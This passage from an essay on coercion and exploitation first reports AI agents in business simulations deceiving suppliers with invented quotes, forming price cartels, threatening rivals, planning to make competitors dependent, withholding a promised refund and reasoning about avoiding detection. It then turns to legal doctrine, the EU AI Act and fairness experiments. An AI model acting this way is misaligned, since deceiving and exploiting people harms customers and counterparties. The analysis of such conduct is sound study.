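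Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own good ones secret. According to Futurism, it denied this several simulated months later. If that advice left Owen with nowhere cheaper to buy, Opus 4.6 is more like Anderson's rescuer who dug the hole than the tug master who found a ship in a storm.

### Making a rival dependent

Claude Fable 5 planned to create a weakness in a competitor that it could exploit. It considered becoming the competitor's wholesaler and "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that it wanted to dictate the competitor's prices. An early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had actually turned a rival into a dependent wholesale customer.

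The first wholesale deal in such a plan might be good for both sides. A rival that can buy cheaply from the machine next door saves time and delivery costs, so it may stop looking for other suppliers. Once it has lost touch with them, the wholesaler can say, "Raise your prices or I will stop selling to you." The rival's disagreement point has fallen because it accepted a fair offer. The later proposal is a threat by the normal baseline, because the rival now expects its usual stock, but by a moral baseline it is a threat only if the rival has some right to keep receiving that stock.

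Fable 5's plan would meet Lord Burrows's first condition for duress, that one party deliberately increased the other's vulnerability. It probably wouldn't meet his second, because the rival would have no existing claim to give up.

### Breaking a price agreement

In the July round, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell for less than $2.15, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

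A penny makes a large difference because the Arena's customers almost always buy the cheapest drink. Suppose they buy 300 bottles. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 100 and makes a profit of $65. If one charges $2.14 while the others stay at the agreed $2.15, it could sell all 300 and make $192. The others then have a reason to charge $2.13, and further undercutting can push the price down towards cost.

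TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents, invented bids from suppliers, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both can be true because a model that deceives people less often on average than its predecessors can still do so in a competition that rewards deception.

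Opus 5 and Sol may not have wronged anyone by undercutting the agreed price. The other sellers lost sales because they trusted a promise, which is a reason to call the undercutting deception. But the promise was to overcharge customers, who gained when the price fell. Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, so by a legal baseline the other sellers had no right to the higher price.

### Five kinds of act

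The episodes are easier to judge once we separate what the models did:

| Act | Example | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Opus 4.8 warns a rival of a price war unless it restores the agreed prices | The rival, and customers if it gives in |
| Exploitation of need | Opus 4.6 charges a high markup to a rival with no stock | The rival, compared with a fair price |
| Creation of dependence | Fable 5 plans to control a rival's supplies | The rival, once it has no other supplier |
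| Deception | Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 tell suppliers about cheaper quotes that don't exist | The suppliers |
| Collusion | Opus 4.6 gets its three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water | Customers |

Only the first row involves an explicit threat. Opus 4.8 told a group of sellers that a competitor, Eastport, "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom." A threat to lower prices is usually harmless competition, like the hot-dog vendor's threat to sell at the beach, but Opus 4.8 used this one to hold together a cartel. It put pressure on a seller who wanted to charge less. If that seller had given in, customers who never saw the message would have paid higher prices.

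Deception can make the other acts worse, but it doesn't require a weak victim. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that wasn't desperate that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also bought from others, and got 40% off. It also promised a customer $3.50 for an expired Snickers bar and never sent the money. The customer had a claim to the money but no practical way to collect it, so the model exploited her weak position as well as lying to her.

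### Does bad behaviour pay?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing by Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, than by earlier models. It reports no examples of the deception or attempts to gain power seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also made much less money than Opus 4.7. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

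The other results count against reading this as evidence that a model has to misbehave to do well. Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics two weeks later and still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. GPT-5.5 won without ever accepting an invitation to fix prices. Much of Opus 4.8's trouble also had nothing to do with honesty, since it often left its machine mostly empty and charged more than customers would pay.

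Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in those five Arena runs. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The difference is suggestive, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if both models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more chances to collude. Andon Labs found that, after allowing for this, Fable 5 still wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

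The models' written reasoning is more troubling than the totals. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect rather than those that do the most harm. When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, its reasoning seemed to focus on the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons.

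The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know what they would do to real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent in a real shop might treat customers better because it believes they are real, or it might wrongly conclude that they aren't. The models were also prompted to seek profit by any means, an instruction that a sensible employer would not give.

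### Models that don't use their leverage

To exploit someone's weak position, an agent has to notice it and demand more because of it. Opus 4.6 did this with Owen, but language models have not always been good at it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adjusted to the situation and to what they could infer about the other side. The models tended to start at one extreme of the range both sides could accept and to aim for fixed points whatever their leverage, and more capable models were no better at adjusting.

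Such a model acts as if the disagreement points in the bargaining formula didn't matter. If it played the boat owner, it might ask for 70 of the 100 whether or not a storm had ruined the fisher's garden. It would be less likely to exploit the storm, but it might also lose the deal by demanding terms that a fisher in a strong position would never accept.

We shouldn't expect this weakness to protect anyone for long. *PieArena* (2026) tested models on exercises from a business-school negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students. Together, the two studies show that a model's failure to use leverage in one test is poor evidence of how a newer model will perform in another. They don't show how fast models improved, because they used different models and exercises.

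### When the buyer has the weaker agent

If both sides use agents, one party may be at a disadvantage just because its agent is worse. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate the prices of 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the listed retail price, which they could have paid without negotiating.

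In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals in the market whose results counted. In parallel versions of the market, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got better terms as both buyer and seller, but the people with Haiku didn't seem to notice that they had done worse.

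Nobody in that experiment needed the money, and a worse price for a second-hand bicycle is not a serious wrong. But the experiment separates two weaknesses that usually go together: having few alternatives and being poorly represented. A buyer with savings and plenty of other sellers to choose from can still get bad terms if her agent fails to mention that she could buy elsewhere.

An agent may be weak in how it chooses as well as in how it haggles. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market with agents for customers and businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A seller that knew this could exploit the agent's defect by answering first and charging the customer more.

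On Valdman's account, whether that is exploitation depends partly on whether the customer could reasonably have refused. She could have refused if she had seen the other offers, but she gave the decision to an agent that never weighed them. Her position is like that of Ora Lee Williams, who bought furniture under a clause she apparently didn't understand. In both cases, the objection that the buyer was ignorant fits better than the usual objection that she was desperate.

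### Who exploits when an agent acts for someone else?

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to let flats. The agent learns from an applicant's emails that she must leave a women's refuge by Friday, and it asks her for £200 a month more than the usual rent. She agrees. The agent gains nothing, and the extra money goes to the landlord, who has never heard of her.

The AI agent used its power over the tenant, and the landlord got richer. Vrousalis's account requires the same party to use the power and get richer, which would mean that nobody exploited the tenant. But a human letting agent on a fixed salary who did the same thing would clearly have exploited her for the landlord's benefit. We should therefore say that an exploiter can seek the gain for someone else.

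This solves the problem for the human agent, who can be blamed for what he did. It may not solve it for software. If the AI agent is not responsible for its actions, we have to look at the people who built it and used it, and what they knew matters. Ferguson's later theory, with its requirement of belief or negligence, gives plausible results here:

| What the landlord did | Is he an exploiter? |
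|---|---|
| Told the agent to look for desperate applicants and charge them more | Yes |
| Told it to do whatever it takes to raise income, and never checked | Probably, through negligence |
| Told it to charge the advertised rent, but an unforeseeable fault made it ask for more | No |

Even in the third case, the landlord should return the extra £200 a month once he finds out, since his only claim to it is a demand he didn't authorise.

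Instructions may control an agent less than the table suggests. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain hard or to be friendly made no clear difference to the prices it got, though the choice of model did. If this holds elsewhere, a landlord could write a considerate prompt and still have an agent that takes advantage of his tenants. The developer, who trained the model and can test it on thousands of cases, would then bear more of the responsibility. The landlord would still be responsible for checking the results, since he can see what his tenants pay.

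Likewise, if GPT-5.2 has no interests, Opus 4.6 didn't wrong it by charging a high markup. In a real market, the loss would fall on Owen's owner, who might be a struggling shopkeeper or a large company. On Sample's theory, which is about unmet needs, only the shopkeeper would have much to complain about, even if the agents' messages were identical in both cases.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

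The European Union's AI Act avoids some of these difficulties by putting the duty on whoever markets or uses the system. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It exploits a vulnerability of a person or a specific group of people.
2. The vulnerability is due to their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation".
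3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of that person or a member of that group.
4. The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" matter for AI agents because a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone, human or machine, meant to distort a person's behaviour. Nobody has to profit, either. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

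Most of what happened in the Arena would fall outside the ban even if the market were real. The article protects people, so it wouldn't cover a company that runs out of stock or depends on a single wholesaler, though competition law might help if the wholesaler were dominant. A cartel that raises the price of water to $3 does affect people, but wanting a drink from a vending machine isn't the kind of social or economic situation the article describes, and paying an extra dollar isn't significant harm.

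Ordinary hard bargaining would probably fall outside the Act's prohibition too. Suppose a car dealer's agent works out that a buyer likes a particular car, so it refuses to go below £9,000 when it would otherwise have accepted £8,500. The buyer has none of the vulnerabilities the Act lists, and she makes an ordinary buying decision, so it is hard to say that the agent has distorted her behaviour. The Act's preamble supports this reading by saying that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

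The tenant leaving the refuge is a harder case. Her circumstances could well count as a specific social or economic situation, and the agent exploits them. But if she would also have taken the flat at the normal rent, the agent affected her rent more than her behaviour. A regulator would have to argue that getting her to accept an unfair price itself distorts her behaviour, and that £200 a month is significant harm to someone with almost nothing. The second point seems easier to establish.

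A clearer example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act is an AI system that targets people in dire financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory loans. These people might not have borrowed without the advertisements, so the system changes what they do, and the debt can harm them for years. An agent that offered a payday borrower another rollover whenever her bank balance fell low enough could meet the conditions in the same way, even if its fees were no higher than its competitors'.

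## One scale or several wrongs: the arguments for degree and for kind

A payday borrower accepts another rollover, and a blackmailer's victim pays, because refusing would be worse. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that almost everyone who buys or sells anything does so for the same reason. If he is right, every bargain belongs on one scale of coercion.

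### Hale: everyone has something to withhold

Suppose a shop sells peanuts for five cents a bag. The law forbids customers to eat them without the owner's consent, even if they could take them without violence, and the owner will lift that prohibition for five cents. A customer pays because the alternatives, going without or dealing with another owner, are no better. Hale thought a worker with no property was in the same position, with far more at stake. The law forbids him to eat other people's food, farm their land or use their machines, so he must accept some employer's terms or starve.

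Workers and customers can also apply pressure, by withholding their labour or their money. An employer who raises wages for fear of losing his staff is giving in to them. Hale called income "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons". Hale's *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, written when the American government was rationing coffee and gasoline, makes a similar claim about peacetime, when freedom of contract decided who got what. On this view, the five kinds of bargain differ in how strong each side's weapons are.

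Hale used the example of a motorist to answer the objection that a robber proposes to harm someone, while a shopkeeper merely declines to help. The motorist says, in effect, "Pay me $1,000 and I will take care not to run you over." He is only proposing not to brake or steer, but we call this a threat because he has a duty to take care. If coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, however, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, the definition is circular in the way that moral baselines can be. Hale therefore held that calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

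This means his theory only weakly supports the view that all five cases involve the same *wrong* in different amounts. The law also forbids people to use one another's bodies without consent. By Hale's reasoning, a woman who will sleep with a man only if he wears a condom is coercing him, and the more he wants her, the more she coerces him. Hale could accept that, since he counted a worker's refusal to work as coercion. But then the amount of coercion, in his sense, doesn't measure how badly anyone has behaved.

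Progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari have revived the argument, and *Are Markets Coercive?* points out that both use it to indict capitalism. To do that, they need to say which coercion is bad. They could consider how important the withheld thing is, how few other options the weaker party has, and how directly the stronger party controls her. The only employer in a remote town would score high on all three, and one of fifty employers in a city would score low. Each factor comes in degrees, but they form a single scale only if enough of one can make up for the lack of another. It is not obvious that a shortage of jobs, however severe, could make an employer who threatens nobody equivalent to one who locks his workers in.

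### Lord Denning's single thread

Lord Denning's attempt to unify the law in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* was less sweeping, because it covered only bargains that courts already refused to enforce. Herbert Bundy was an elderly farmer whose only valuable asset was a farmhouse worth about £10,000. He had already mortgaged it for £7,500 to support his son's company. In December 1969 an assistant bank manager visited with completed forms that raised the total to £11,000, and Bundy signed them on the spot without independent advice. The company traded for a few more months. After it stopped, the bank tried to evict Bundy, but the England and Wales Court of Appeal ruled that it could not.

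Denning grouped together five situations in which English courts had given relief:

- Someone who holds another person's goods demands more than he is owed before he will return them.
- A buyer gets property from a poor and ignorant person for much less than it is worth.
- Someone gains an advantage by abusing a relationship of trust.
- Someone applies improper pressure, as a bank did to the father of a forger in *Williams v Bayley*.
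- A rescuer overcharges a ship in danger.

He thought "inequality of bargaining power" was common to them all. He proposed that the law should help a person who agrees to very unfair terms without independent advice, if need, desire, ignorance or infirmity has badly weakened that person's bargaining power and undue influence or pressure has also played a part.

These conditions do not obviously measure one thing. Bundy could have refused and kept what remained of his house, so his alternatives were good. His weakness was that he trusted the bank and loved his son. The captain of a sinking ship may understand the bargain perfectly but have no alternative. A solicitor's advice could have saved Bundy, but the legal scholar Hugh Beale remarked that a captain drifting on to the rocks could have the whole House of Lords aboard to advise him and still be open to exploitation.

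The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected Denning's principle in *National Westminster Bank Plc v Morgan* (1985). Janet Morgan and her husband were about to lose their home to a building society. Their bank lent them about £14,200 to pay off the building society and took a new mortgage on the house. The manager spoke to Mrs Morgan at her home for about five minutes and told her that the mortgage would not cover her husband's business debts, although the document set no such limit. When the bank later tried to take possession, she argued that it had used undue influence.

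She lost because the judges found an ordinary relationship between a bank and its customer, and no unfair advantage in the loan. Lord Scarman, with whom the others agreed, questioned whether the law needed a general principle against unequal bargaining power, because Parliament had taken on the task through measures such as consumer credit law. The Supreme Court deferred to Parliament in the same way in the Times Travel case.

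*Morgan* ended Denning's principle in English law, but it was a poor test of it. Mrs Morgan borrowed on normal commercial terms to save her home, so she would probably have lost even under that principle, which requires very unfair terms. Scarman's point about Parliament concerns who should correct unequal bargains, not whether duress, abuse of trust and overcharging are different wrongs. The legal scholars Paterson and Bant list *Morgan* among several cases that rejected or limited the principle, but they also describe an understanding that contracts between businesses and consumers are profoundly unequal.

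### Separate wrongs

Australia's highest court came closer to explaining why the wrongs might be separate. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), a couple who spoke imperfect English had mortgaged a block of shops to guarantee the debts of their son's company. The bank knew the company was in trouble and had helped it look prosperous by choosing which of its cheques to dishonour, but didn't tell the couple. The court set the mortgage aside.

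*Unconscionability, Undue Influence and the Limits of Intervention in Contractual Dealings* (1986) explains how two judges, Mason and Deane, distinguished undue influence from unconscionable dealing. Undue influence, like duress, concerns the quality of the weaker party's consent, while unconscionable dealing concerns the stronger party's conduct. In Mason's view, a court can set aside an unconscionable bargain even if the weaker party's will was "independent and voluntary". That view supports the claim that coercion and exploitation affect consent differently.

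According to the article, the distinction is probably less sharp than this. Judges can't examine a person's will in isolation, so they decide whether she consented partly by looking at how the other side behaved. Mason himself thought both doctrines came from one general principle against taking unfair advantage of someone at a special disadvantage.

We can distinguish coercion from exploitation without examining anyone's will by asking what the stronger party should have done instead. Beth should have left Henry and his affair alone. The merchant who charged a distressed captain £5,000 for an anchor should have sold it for less, and leaving the captain alone would not have helped him. A threat makes its victim's position worse, while an exploitative offer takes advantage of a position that is already bad, so Henry's complaint and the captain's seem to differ in kind.

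The woman drowning at sea is an exception because she does not want the stranger to leave her alone, even if his demand for payment is a threat. Anyone who argues that coercion and exploitation are separate wrongs therefore needs a moral baseline to cover her case.

The right remedy seems to depend on whether the victim needs the deal rather than on whether someone threatened her. This weakens the simple argument that courts should cancel coerced bargains and correct the price of exploitative ones. Courts cancelled Bundy's mortgage and the Amadios' although the banks had threatened nobody. They could do so without hurting the parents, who had received almost nothing in return. The captain of a sinking ship, by contrast, needs his tow, so cancelling the deal could hurt him.

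Some libertarians draw a much sharper line. An article in Mises Daily criticises the economist Friedrich Hayek for allowing "degrees" of coercion and stretching the word to cover a spouse's nagging. It argues that nagging differs in kind from physical violence because the nagged spouse is free to leave. This is plausible about nagging, but if only violence counts as coercion, blackmail falls on the same side of the line as nagging, even though Beth's threat to expose Henry has more in common with a threat to hit him.

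### Continuous pressure with a moral dividing line

On a mixed view, pressure varies continuously but its moral effect does not. In one version, the agreement stops binding once the pressure leaves the weaker party no acceptable alternative. Critics usually object that adding one pound to the price can't make such a difference. That may be true, but a vague boundary can still matter. Children gradually become able to make medical decisions, for example, but doctors still have to treat a five-year-old's refusal of surgery differently from an adult's.

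Another version gives weight to how the weakness arose. Combining the two produces four kinds of case:

| | Mild pressure | No acceptable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger party came across the weakness | Ordinary bargain | Binding at a fair price |
| The stronger party wrongfully created it | Wrong, but may still bind | Not binding |

The columns differ in the amount of pressure, and the rows differ in what the stronger party has to answer for. Anderson's two rescuers both belong in the right-hand column, one in each row.

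But causing someone's weakness comes in degrees too, as the cases of Times Travel and the payday borrower show. If a lender wrongfully caused a tenth of a borrower's need and then charged her a fair rate to meet it, he would still owe her for that tenth, because a fair price doesn't repair the damage. This suggests that the cause of the weakness and the price are separate grounds for complaint, even when the stronger party caused only a small part of the weakness.

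### Can we do without the concept of coercion?

Hale's charge of circularity suggests that the word "coercion" may add nothing once we have listed what the stronger party proposed, what else the weaker party could have done and what she paid. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, focuses instead on *domination*, which roughly means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power.

Dropping the word would avoid some arguments about definitions, but we would still need something like the inheritance view to explain why a threat can invalidate a promise. The sceptic also still has to answer the question of degree or kind. He must say whether enough of one item on his list, such as poor alternatives, can amount to another, such as a threat to do something wrongful. If it can't, he still believes in separate wrongs, even if he uses different names for them.

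### What experiments have found

Many of these arguments rely on what people would say about a case, and researchers can check that. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported telephone surveys of Canadians. One question described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of 107 people, 82% thought this unfair. In another, a landlord learned that his tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move, so he raised the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. This time 91% objected, though the landlord, like the store, had neither threatened anyone nor caused the need.

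In a more revealing pair of questions, an employee of a photocopying shop earned $9 an hour, but unemployment had risen and similar shops were paying $7. Of the respondents, 83% called it unfair for the owner to cut the employee's wage to $7, but only 27% called it unfair to hire a replacement at $7 after the employee left. Both workers faced the same job market and got the same wage, so a scale based only on the worker's alternatives would rate the two cases the same. People seem to have judged the wage against what the worker was used to, a standard much like Nozick's normal baseline.

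Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020) presented Americans with more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts, in which people agreed to something they would have refused had they known the truth. Large majorities said that the deceived people had given valid consent, contrary to the standard philosophical view that serious deception invalidates it. But respondents largely agreed that coercion and incapacity do invalidate consent. These findings suggest that many people think threats and lies affect consent differently, but they don't show what people think about someone who understands a harsh offer and has no other option.

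In those studies, participants judged imaginary situations. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, asked 209 people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search the phones in another room. A separate group only imagined the request. In the first of two experiments, 100 of 103 people handed over their phones, although most of those who imagined the request thought a reasonable person would refuse. Those who faced the request also felt less free to say no than the others expected. In the second experiment, telling people that they could refuse made no significant difference.

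The experimenter hadn't threatened anyone, so most theories wouldn't count this as coercion. But the results are a reason to be careful with imagined cases, including those that philosophers use. Someone picturing Bundy with the bank's forms in front of him may underestimate how hard it was for him to send the manager away.

Sommers and Bohns (2026), in *Forms of Commitment*, found that people felt more pressure to allow a phone search when asked in writing than when asked aloud. In a second experiment, participants regarded written consent as more binding than spoken consent. Asking for a signature may therefore make an agreement seem more binding while making the person signing feel less free.

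Such findings can correct a claim about what "we" all think, as the blackmail experiment corrected the theory that the deceived wife is the main victim. Judges can also learn from them how jurors are likely to understand a word like "consent". But Sommers cautions that surveys of the public don't necessarily show what is right or what the law should be. An economist can defend the shovel price as fair by arguing that it left shovels for the people who needed them most, and 82% disapproval doesn't refute that argument.

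The fairness surveys are also poorly suited to distinguishing differences of degree from differences of kind. They offered four answers, from completely fair to very unfair, so people who objected to two acts for unrelated reasons could give both the same rating. A better experiment would independently vary the weaker party's alternatives and the cause of her weakness, then ask participants how wrong each bargain was and why.
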